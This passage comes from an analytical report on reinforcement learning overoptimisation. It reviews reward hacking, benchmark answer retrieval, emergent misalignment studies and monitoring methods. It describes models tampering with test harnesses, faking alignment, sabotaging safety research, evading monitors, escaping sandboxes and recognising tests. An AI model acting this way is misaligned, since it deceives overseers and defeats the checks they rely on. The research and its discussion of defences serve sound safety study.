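Among released models, OpenAI's come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Both o1 and o3 reportedly started from GPT-4o, and o3 probably had about ten times as much RL compute as o1. In Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rate is 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. More RL compute may explain the increase, but OpenAI may also have changed the training tasks, the checks and the safety training between models.

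Checkpoints from a single run avoid some of these problems because they share a base model and most of the recipe. Højmark and colleagues used four checkpoints from o3's training, but they measured how strongly beliefs about the grader influenced the model, not how often it gamed tasks. In another of their tests, two checkpoints from the same line of models took actions aimed at the grader in 39% and 42% of transcripts, a much smaller difference than in the test about breaking promises. The shape of a dose–response curve could therefore depend on which behaviour the researchers count.

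Smaller experiments have measured gaming itself more often. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) evaluated 67 checkpoints from 18 runs on multiple-choice questions with hints, such as the user's preferred answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed models of three sizes and found that the share of newly credited points that better graders rejected rose by about 25 percentage points during each run. These studies used environments or graders with known weaknesses, so their results may not apply to a frontier run whose developer fixes loopholes during training.

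Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues state in their abstract that a larger "RL reasoning budget" slightly increases gaming. Their experiment varied how long finished models could think before answering, while the amount of RL each model had received stayed the same, so the result is not a dose–response curve for RL training. For some models, the thinking limits were 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six models gamed more with the larger budget, although the difference was unclear for three of them. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all.

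Developers could run a partial version of the missing experiment without paying for new training by testing checkpoints they have already saved. They would need to record which tasks they used and which repairs they made between checkpoints, since a later checkpoint may have been trained on harder problems or with better checks, as well as with more RL. Giving each checkpoint the same safety training before testing it would also show whether any increase in gaming persists in a model they would release.

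## Narrow objectives and effects beyond the trained tasks

An RL objective is narrow when training covers few kinds of task, repeats a small set of problems many times, or scores only a small part of the result. An objective can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others, and a developer can spend heavily on narrow or broad objectives. Narrow training could leave a model strong on benchmarks but weak at ordinary work. It could also teach habits that spread to situations the training never included.

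### What makes an objective narrow

RL gives a model practice only in the skills its training tasks require. A model trained with RL only on competition mathematics gets no practice in asking customers what they need, however many problems it attempts.

Training many times on the same few problems gives more chances to reinforce tricks that work only on those problems. A score is a poor measure of quality if bad work can earn full marks. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can do this by tampering with the program that tests its solution.

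Mathematics training, coding in a company's own product and personality training are narrow in different ways:

| Training | Kinds of task | Distinct problems | What the score checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | One | Few or many | The final answer |
| Coding with a product's own tools | One field, many activities | Usually many | Tests, sometimes users' reactions |
| A personality reward | Almost any conversation | Many | Style |

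Checking only the final answer is enough for someone who needs just the number. It is too narrow if the user needs a proof, because it tests very little of the reasoning.

Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI and now leads model development at Cursor, argues that RL does not generalise beyond the tasks it covers, according to Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, a summary of a 2025 interview. If he is right, developers should train models on the work their customers will bring. Cursor designs its models and its product together, and it trains Composer for coding. That training is narrow by the standards of a general assistant, but this matters little to customers who use Composer only for programming.

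### The goblin reward

A personality reward can apply to conversations on any subject and still be narrow, because it scores only the answer's style. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality. Its prompt asked for playful language, and a reward encouraged that style in training. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that this reward gave high scores to metaphors about creatures.

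ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

The prompt explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared training outputs with the creature words to outputs without them for the same tasks. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

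OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Equal proportional growth can still leave a large gap between the two rates. For example, if both grow fivefold, one might go from 1% to 5% of responses and the other from 0.01% to 0.05%.

The habit could then grow through later training. Developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning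 them in Codex, its coding product.

### Grok 4's benchmark scores and its usefulness

The best-known complaint that heavy RL had made a model narrow was about xAI's Grok 4. When it launched in July 2025, it led many benchmarks in mathematics, science and abstract puzzles, but within days users reported that it was less useful than they expected from its scores. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, called it "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked", meaning that xAI had tuned it for benchmarks at the expense of ordinary use.

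Some early results supported him. On Yupp, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, Grok 4 ranked 66th after about 6,000 real queries, below its predecessor Grok 3. Grok 4 also did less well on some benchmarks that xAI had not featured. Epoch AI measured its score on FrontierMath at 12–14%, compared with 19% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

But Lambert also considered Grok 4 a major technical achievement. When he asked for a map of everything he had written on his website in two years, it found far more of the correct links than OpenAI's Deep Research, a product built for such searches. It also came first on Deep Research Bench, a test of web research. Neither task resembles an exam question, so some of its skill had carried over to practical work. Its performance was still uneven, and it did not complete a request to rank the stations on a Californian railway line by their distance from a McDonald's.

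Users' votes are an imperfect measure of usefulness because they also reflect tone and speed. Yupp blamed Grok 4's low rank on slow answers, although the site's top model, GPT-4.5, was also very slow. Alternatively, xAI may have done too little of the training that makes a model pleasant to use. Showing that RL caused the low rank would require comparing Grok 4 with an earlier checkpoint on the same everyday queries, and xAI has published no such comparison.

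### Benchmark answers that models looked up

A sudden gain on a single benchmark can mean that a model has found the answers. At the AI developer Poolside, a model in RL training improved by 20% over one weekend on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on fixing software bugs. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the public ranking, ahead of much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had been reading the correct fixes in the projects' code history. After Poolside removed the history, reviewers found other exploits.

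Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 by having an agent read 731 of the model's attempts at SWE-bench Pro. The agent saw each problem and everything the model did, but not whether the solution passed. The audit found retrieval in 63% of successful solutions. The model copied the published fix or the corrected file from the web almost word for word in 57% of attempts and searched the code history in 9%, according to Jain.

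The model sometimes worked out that a fix must exist. One task involved a 2019 bug in the program jq, which the model could not reproduce because the test machine had a newer version installed. It concluded that the bug had already been fixed and searched for the fix.

Programmers routinely look up fixes, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. But a customer's new bug has no published fix, so a score that depends on retrieval overstates what the model can do for that customer. This is one reason Cursor prefers tests based on private code. The audit also has a weakness, because the auditor is a language model and Cursor gives no error rate for it.

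Retrieving answers probably explains only part of the recent progress on this benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, Opus 4.8 lost 14 points and Composer 2.5 lost 21, both well under half of that gain.

### From training environments to real work

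Roboticists call the difference between a machine's performance in simulation and in reality the sim-to-real gap. The gap is sometimes negligible. The company Figure used RL to train a simulated robot to walk, and the resulting model worked on a real robot without changes. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that the approach works less well for many other tasks. He argues that a similar gap helps explain why rapid progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity has had only a modest effect on lawyers, architects and salespeople. He does not expect massive disruption in other professions by 2028.

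In September 2026, three researchers who train models discussed the same possibility in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI developer Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at anything people put into a benchmark or an environment but continue to fall short at everything else. He thought this unlikely because models trained with RL already generalise in practice.

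John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge and put more weight on bottlenecks. A model can write far more code than a person, but it will not make a researcher a hundred times more productive if it has poor judgement or cannot check its own work. He also said that each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after a month or so. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, was most uncertain about the method itself, because combining today's model designs with RL may fall far short of the best learner that a chip could run.

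These are judgements, not measurements, but Schulman's point helps reconcile the evidence on Grok 4. Skills can carry over from training while a model's weakest skill still limits what people can do with it. In that case, more RL on exam problems would raise benchmark scores without removing the limit.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

The goblin habit was harmless, but a worse one might spread in the same way. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. In the original example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions (summarised in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could also lead to broad misbehaviour (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025).

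The researchers ran RL in exploitable coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the set-up with the same three exploits. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to any value, end the program before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to a pass.

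*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that Claude rarely discovered such exploits on its own. So Anthropic's researchers either described the exploits in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents about them.

After the model learned to hack, its behaviour also worsened in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. It pretended to share its developer's aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and tried to disrupt monitoring. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's evaluations. Training on the documents alone had not raised the overall misalignment score, which suggests that the RL stage caused the change.

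Preventing the hacking stopped misbehaviour from spreading to other tasks, and so did varied safety training. Rogero reports that training on human preferences in ordinary conversations removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

The third remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other situations. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that hacks against instructions may generalise from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt permits the hack, the model has done nothing bad to generalise from.

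Rogero cautions that researchers poorly understand why inoculation works, and that it has gaps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so a model may behave well until a prompt contains a cue that triggers it. Inoculation also leaves the developer with a model that hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* used a small Qwen model to compare inoculation with penalties for detected hacks. The best methods produced models that performed as well as those trained without a loophole.

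### Replications on open models

Jose and Stastny provide the clearest independent confirmation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors, using a prompt that described two exploits. Each run lasted only 24 steps, about one pass through the problems. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score between 0 and 1. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The same RL in a repaired environment did not increase misalignment, so the hacking caused the increase, not RL in general.

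The researchers also tried to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Its responses then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. After RL, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. The earlier responses were therefore a poor guide to how RL would change the model.

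In these runs, misalignment rose as hacking became dominant. It then levelled off because groups in which every rollout passes provide no training signal. Further training on the same problems would have used more compute with little effect on the model's behaviour.

Golechha and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, got weaker results with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models. Most models learned to hack, but misalignment varied greatly between tests. In one test, the model assists a trading firm and can win a larger role for itself by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. In another, it can try to stop the firm from installing a monitor. The table shows how often models did so after training on synthetic documents and then RL:

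| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor | Overall misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall score includes other tests on which the models rarely misbehaved. Some of the smaller model's misbehaviour may not have come from hacking, because a control model trained without the exploits also became slightly more misaligned. Inoculation prompts did not clearly help, and models given them had the highest rates of misbehaviour on these two tests. However, the researchers tried each prompt in only one run, and their KL penalty may have weakened the effect the prompts were meant to prevent.

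Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misalignment when they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B in a varied set of coding environments, without hints or synthetic documents. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. The researchers had designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every task, but GPT-OSS found one that did, replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

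The cheating carried over to new tasks, including a chess game against a strong program, but the training did not change the model's results on Anthropic's six misalignment tests. The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation by telling the model, partway through training, that hacking was evil. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and the test results again did not change.

Fine-tuning on insecure code did make both models misaligned, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the lack of documents about reward hacking made a difference, since such documents may teach a model to associate reward hacking with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their RL may have been too short or poorly tuned.

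Evidence from OpenAI's own training fits this milder picture. Its study of metagaming, quoted in a comment under Yudelson and Ivanov's post, found no case of the model taking on a malicious persona when it acted badly. The late o3 checkpoint in that study still falsified records in most attempts, so a model can misbehave seriously in some situations without becoming malicious in general.

### More varied environments

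Millidge's view that RL generalises suggests that the remedy for narrowness is broader training, which a larger budget can pay for. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. If a developer increased its number of distinct tasks by that much and its RL compute tenfold, with rollouts of the same length, the model would make 60% fewer attempts at each task, so training would be less repetitive despite the much higher spending.

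Adding tasks does not by itself improve the score. OpenAI's Nerdy reward favoured creature words in about three-quarters of the datasets, so more datasets of the same kind would mostly have given the model more chances to be rewarded for mentioning goblins. Adding more coding tasks still confines training to one field. If RL generalises well, it can spread a habit of cheating as easily as a useful skill, as it did in Yudelson and Ivanov's chess test.

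Researchers disagree about whether training on a wider variety of exploits limits emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that it makes it worse. A model can memorise three exploits, but if it faces hundreds, the simplest solution may be a general tendency to seek reward, which could affect its behaviour everywhere. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a few exploits encourage a single identity as a cheat, while many teach separate tricks.

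Their own result fits the second idea, but Anthropic's does not, because its production environments were probably at least as varied as theirs and it saw the strongest spread. The studies also differ in their models, their use of synthetic documents and the details of RL, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of variety. An experiment could isolate it by training copies of one model on three, thirty and three hundred kinds of exploit, with the same amount of RL for each.

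## Does heavy spending signal a risk of overoptimisation?

The argument that heavy RL spending puts a model at risk of overoptimisation has four premises:

1. Higher spending means more optimisation pressure.
2. More pressure on an imperfect proxy reward eventually widens the gap between that reward and the developer's real goal.
3. The gap shows in the behaviour of the released model.
4. Precautions do not grow as fast as spending.

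All four have to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 LessWrong post, presents an early version of the argument. Nearly all the cheating it describes came from models trained with extensive RL. The post suggests that RL makes models more persistent and inventive, which helps with cheating as well as honest work, and that flawed rewards may reinforce cheating directly. It also offers a rival explanation, that older models could not have carried out such exploits even if inclined to.

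### Spending and optimisation pressure

The link between spending and optimisation pressure is clearest when one developer trains the same base model for longer. Cursor scaled RL twentyfold from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, using the same pretrained model. It reports that Composer 1.5 quickly passed Composer 1 on an internal benchmark and kept improving. Composer 1.5 had clearly moved much further towards the behaviour its rewards reinforced.

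But a run can also use a lot of compute without raising the reward. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a run that trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Training accuracy rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50–54% after about 150. The researchers used the checkpoint from step 460, when accuracy was 50%, so about two-thirds of the compute went into steps that did not raise accuracy.

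Some compute goes to training that is later discarded, so it adds to spending without optimising the released model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

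Optimisation pressure can still change a model's behaviour after its training score levels off. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. At first, many of its solutions were correct but also overwrote the function. Late in some runs, solutions that only overwrote the function replaced them. Both kinds earned the reward for correctness, so the training score could not show the change.

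Spending is a reasonable guide to optimisation pressure when a developer scales up one training recipe, but a poor one for comparing developers, because their models, rollout lengths and amounts of discarded work differ.

### Pressure and the gap from the true goal

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis gives a general reason to expect the gap to widen. People care about many aspects of an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, and a reward compresses them into one number, so very different answers can earn the same score. A flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and if the fabricated one is easier to produce, training will tend towards it. The gold-model experiments found the same pattern with learned reward models, as the proxy score kept rising after the true score had peaked.

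Even if RL eventually makes the true result worse, a developer may stop long before that point. Until then, true quality may still be rising, only more slowly than the training score, so a wider gap between the two need not mean a worse model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further RL on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained extensively with RL for coding. Scores on the four coding benchmarks that Cognition lists still rose by 4.5 to 5.8 percentage points. If Moonshot's heavy RL had pushed Kimi K3 past its peak on coding, more training of the same general kind would be unlikely to improve it.

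These benchmarks are proxies too, so a model that had learned to exploit tests might also have gained on them. Reading what the model did gives better evidence. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a paper from an open project on training agents, compared 300 attempts at software tasks before RL with 300 attempts at the same tasks afterwards. The largest and most consistent change was that the model explored more, and the paper concluded that the model had gained real ability.

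The kind of flaw in the reward can matter more than the amount of training. *Steering RL Training* also ran the same recipe in an environment without the loophole. Runs in both environments took 200 steps and about 12 GPU-hours. On test problems that offered the loophole, models trained with it hacked about 79% of the time, while models trained without it almost never did.

### From training to the released model

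To test whether flaws in real environments affect a model's later behaviour, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own RL environments that models had hacked in real runs or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed computer system it was supposed to work in), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic had also traced Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code for specific test cases partly to RL that rewarded it.

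However, that experiment used only bad environments, whereas a real run mixes them with many sound ones. Developers also add safety training before release. On one test, such training nearly eliminated o3's falsification of records, so a released model may not keep a habit it learned in RL.

However, a low rate on a test may not carry over to real use. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which pursues its grader's approval should do well on alignment tests, since those have graders too. They show GPT-5.5 recognising one of their tests and submitting the code it thought was expected. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.

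A developer's tests can miss serious misalignment. During a cybersecurity exercise that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its incidents, but found no single root cause.

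This reply goes too far if it treats gaming in a released model as support for the argument and the absence of visible gaming only as a sign that the model is hiding it, because then no observation could count against the argument. One test that finds no gaming is weak evidence that a model does not game its tasks, but the same result across many different tests deserves real weight.

### Whether precautions keep up

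The best evidence that precautions can lag also comes from Anthropic. By spring 2026, it was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to rule on each one. Flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix or remove them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and required each one to pass a new review before training on it resumed.

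Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. This matters because OpenAI's monitoring experiment found that rewarding a model for an innocent-looking chain of thought can teach it to hide its cheating.

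Developers have strong reasons to catch up. Reward hacking makes their products less useful and hinders further RL, according to the 2025 LessWrong post. Anthropic lost a month of changes to its environments because of the freeze. After the security incidents it disclosed in July, the company also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in RL, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

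These responses came only after problems appeared, and they did not remove every flaw. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. But this is one company's account of one year and includes no spending figures, so it shows that checking can fall behind the production of environments, but not that it usually falls behind spending.

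### Why checking may fall behind capability

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that this could be a lasting problem because coding agents can now produce complex programs more easily than anyone can verify them. This reverses the usual assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one. People rarely state everything they want from a program, and often notice a missing requirement only when they see a result that violates it. Checks therefore miss some requirements, and training pushes the model to exploit those gaps.

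The team judges a check by whether it is cheap enough to use at the scale of training, how much of the user's intent it covers, and how well it resists gaming. Each familiar method falls short on one of these:

| Method | Cheap at scale | Covers the user's intent | Resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only a thin layer | Fairly well |
| Language-model graders | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
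| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The problem gets worse as the model improves. When the team sorted tasks by how often a model solved them, faulty tasks made up a much larger share of those it never solved. Some had instructions only a few words long, and others had tests for something that was not in the instructions. A developer that drops solved tasks and keeps unsolved ones will therefore concentrate training on tasks where an exploit may be the only way to pass, unless it filters out the faulty ones.

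Using a model as the checker introduces other errors. The Qwen team built an agent to grade entire programs and compared its choices with the original test suites. The first version often read the code without running it. Later versions sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. When the team added more rules, the share fell to 59.6%.

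*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also finds that checking an agent's behaviour is often a bigger obstacle than the limits of its ability.

*VeriHarness* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It has a model check its own attempts against evidence from the files and programs in its environment, including the points on which those attempts agree. Revising answers this way improved average results by more than six points with each of two models, which suggests that checking can improve without a stronger model. However, the researchers used the method only to improve the answers of finished models, and left training on its verdicts for later work. They have not shown that it would stay reliable over thousands of training steps in which a model earns rewards for fooling it.

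*The Verification Horizon* gives good reason to doubt any fixed reward, but it does not measure how fast developers' precautions grow. In its experiment with a regularly updated monitor, nearly all the successful solutions were clean, which shows that a developer can keep pace at least for a while.

### Precautions that weaken the link

Keeping the tests out of the model's reach removes some exploits. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, the tests run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work. Most tests also recheck features from earlier steps, so an agent generally cannot pass a new step by breaking an old one. On tasks that ask for faster code, the agent earns credit only if its program is both correct and faster than a reference solution, so it gets no credit for a program that is fast because it skips the work.

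Better graders can also close loopholes. The Qwen team found that when graders of web pages were given only source code and screenshots, they encouraged models to write longer and longer code. When the grader opened each page in a browser and used it, test scores were higher and the code stayed about the same length. Earlier experiments with retrained reward models and graders showed that updating a learned reward during training helps in a similar way.

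A monitor can work even when it makes mistakes, depending on how the developer uses it. *Steering RL Training* compared penalising suspected hacks with excluding them from the training update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near zero, while under exclusion it rose to 0.9%, apparently because harmless-looking solutions that also overwrote the test function still earned rewards. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. Another monitor, which read the model's internal activity, was right only about 80% of the time but kept hacking at zero, so accuracy alone does not show how well a monitor will work. In some runs, the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

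Varied tasks make memorising one trick less useful, although researchers disagree about whether a wide variety of exploits would limit or encourage a general habit of cheating. The effect also depends on what the extra tasks reward. Anthropic found that adding alignment environments to RL reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

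Several of these precautions add to RL spending. A second model that inspects every rollout uses compute, and so do alignment environments. A large RL budget may therefore partly reflect care. A developer that removed its monitors to save money would have a lower RL share but a riskier model.

### Grok 4, Composer and Claude

Grok 4 best fits the argument that heavy RL spending signals overoptimisation. xAI advertised RL "at pretraining scale", and the model had the highest average gaming rate of the frontier models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. However, the rate depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers gave models a permitted way out of impossible tasks, gaming fell sharply for Grok 4 and OpenAI's models, while it stayed about the same or rose slightly for the others. Part of Grok 4's high rate therefore reflects how it handles impossible tasks when the prompt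 gives it no permitted way out. The researchers had no access to the frontier models' training data, so they could not tell whether gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded or from the style of reasoning that RL generally produces.

A developer can spend heavily on post-training and still fix the exploits that appear, as Cursor did with Composer. Composer's post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model, and Cursor then continued to train it on real users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two exploits that followed in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor had been discarding rollouts with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then counted broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making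 risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The editing rate was dropping steeply when monitoring caught the problem, and Cursor changed the reward.

In a comparison on live traffic, the continued training made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up and the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. This is some evidence that the model was not overoptimised from its users' point of view, but the evidence is weak if the reward drew on the same reactions. Jackson and colleagues argue that paying users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted hack alerts developers to a flaw.

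The repairs did not stop gaming elsewhere. Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply once Cursor blocked access to published fixes. Jain shows one attempt in which the model found the fix in the project's history, read it and applied it with a single command.

The Claude models do not fit a simple pattern. Anthropic has not disclosed its RL spending. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 had the lowest gaming rates in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in most of its attempts at MirrorCode. On coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when prompted not to, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Both rates were high but lower than those of every earlier Claude model in the comparison.

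Later Claude models also behaved better on some tests. In a simulation of the exercise that went wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's models over time, and it did not increase during the RL runs that Anthropic examined. Both behaviours would probably worsen if more RL made models generally less reliable, although neither is the same as overoptimisation.

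Three cases are too few to establish a correlation, even with perfect data. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance. An 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 comparable models.

The data are also not comparable. xAI's claim probably refers to chip time, Cursor did not state a unit, and there is no figure for Claude. One measure of gaming counts gamed attempts, while another counts points lost when loopholes are closed, and no single test covers all three developers' models. Adding DeepSeek's R1-Zero would weaken the pattern, because its RL share was very small when measured in FLOP but its exploit rate was high.

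### Signal and cause

A signal is any fact that changes the estimated probability of overoptimisation, given what is already known, whether or not it causes the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies make coding agents and another 100 make general assistants. Heavy RL spenders make up 80 of the coding companies and 20 of the general-assistant companies. Half of the coding companies and a tenth of the general-assistant companies end up with an overoptimised model, regardless of spending. Across both groups, 42% of heavy spenders have an overoptimised model, compared with 18% of the rest. Spending is a useful signal in this example, but cutting it would not reduce the risk, which comes from coding rewards that a model can game.

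The strength of a signal depends on how much more often it appears when the problem is present. For a second illustration, suppose that half of 200 models are overoptimised. Heavy spending occurs in 80% of the overoptimised models and 60% of the others. That makes 80 + 60 = 140 heavy spenders, of which 80 are overoptimised:

80 ÷ 140 ≈ 57%

Learning that a developer spent heavily therefore raises the probability from 50% to only 57%. Now suppose a direct test, such as a comparison of the model's scores with expert judgements, flags 80% of the overoptimised models and 10% of the others:

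80 ÷ (80 + 10) ≈ 89%

The test and heavy spending identify the same share of overoptimised models, but the test is far more informative because it rarely flags a sound one. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, learning that spending was heavy raises the probability that a flagged model is overoptimised only from 89% to 91%.

Heavy spending on RL can contribute to overoptimisation and still be a poor signal of it. If RL budgets keep growing until 95% of overoptimised models and 90% of others count as heavily trained, learning that a model was heavily trained will raise an initial 50% probability of overoptimisation to only 51%. Heavy spending could still be contributing to the problem in every overoptimised model that was heavily trained.

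### Better indicators

Four measurements would say more about overoptimisation than a budget does:

| Indicator | What it would show | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate by checkpoint | Whether cheating grows as training continues | The developer, or outside evaluators with access to checkpoints |
| Gap between training reward and held-out human judgement | Whether a rising score still means better work | The developer, with independent judges |
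| Passes over each task | How often training repeats the same problems | The developer |
| KL distance from the model before RL | How far training has moved the model | The developer, or anyone if both models are open |

The hacking rate at successive training checkpoints comes closest to answering this question, provided that the test tasks and detection method stay the same. The Qwen team has published these rates for one of its models, and OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to four checkpoints from o3's training. A rate that levels off early would suggest that further training adds little risk. Detection should not rely only on what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues report that researchers found distinct internal patterns in Claude Fable 5 for more and less hackable environments, and that the difference grew during training.

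Human judges would be able to tell when further optimisation starts to make a model worse, if they have enough time and expertise. People given three minutes per question accepted more wrong answers from a model after RL, so quick ratings could hide the problem. The judgements must also stay out of the reward. Feedback from Cursor's users was a valuable check on Composer, but it became less independent once Cursor began training on it.

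The number of passes over each task is easy to calculate from a training log. The mathematics run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* drew 128 problems per step for 460 steps from a set of about 17,000. That is about 59,000 draws, or roughly 3.5 passes over the set, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. A developer could publish this number without revealing any tasks. It would be more useful alongside the share of environments that reviewers had flagged, such as Anthropic's figure of more than 10%, because the number of passes does not show whether the tasks have loopholes.

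KL distance measures how much the model has changed more directly than compute does. A developer reporting it would have to state the reference model, the prompts and whether the figure is per token or per answer. The safe distance depends on the reward, so a KL figure is most useful alongside a measure of true quality at the same checkpoints.

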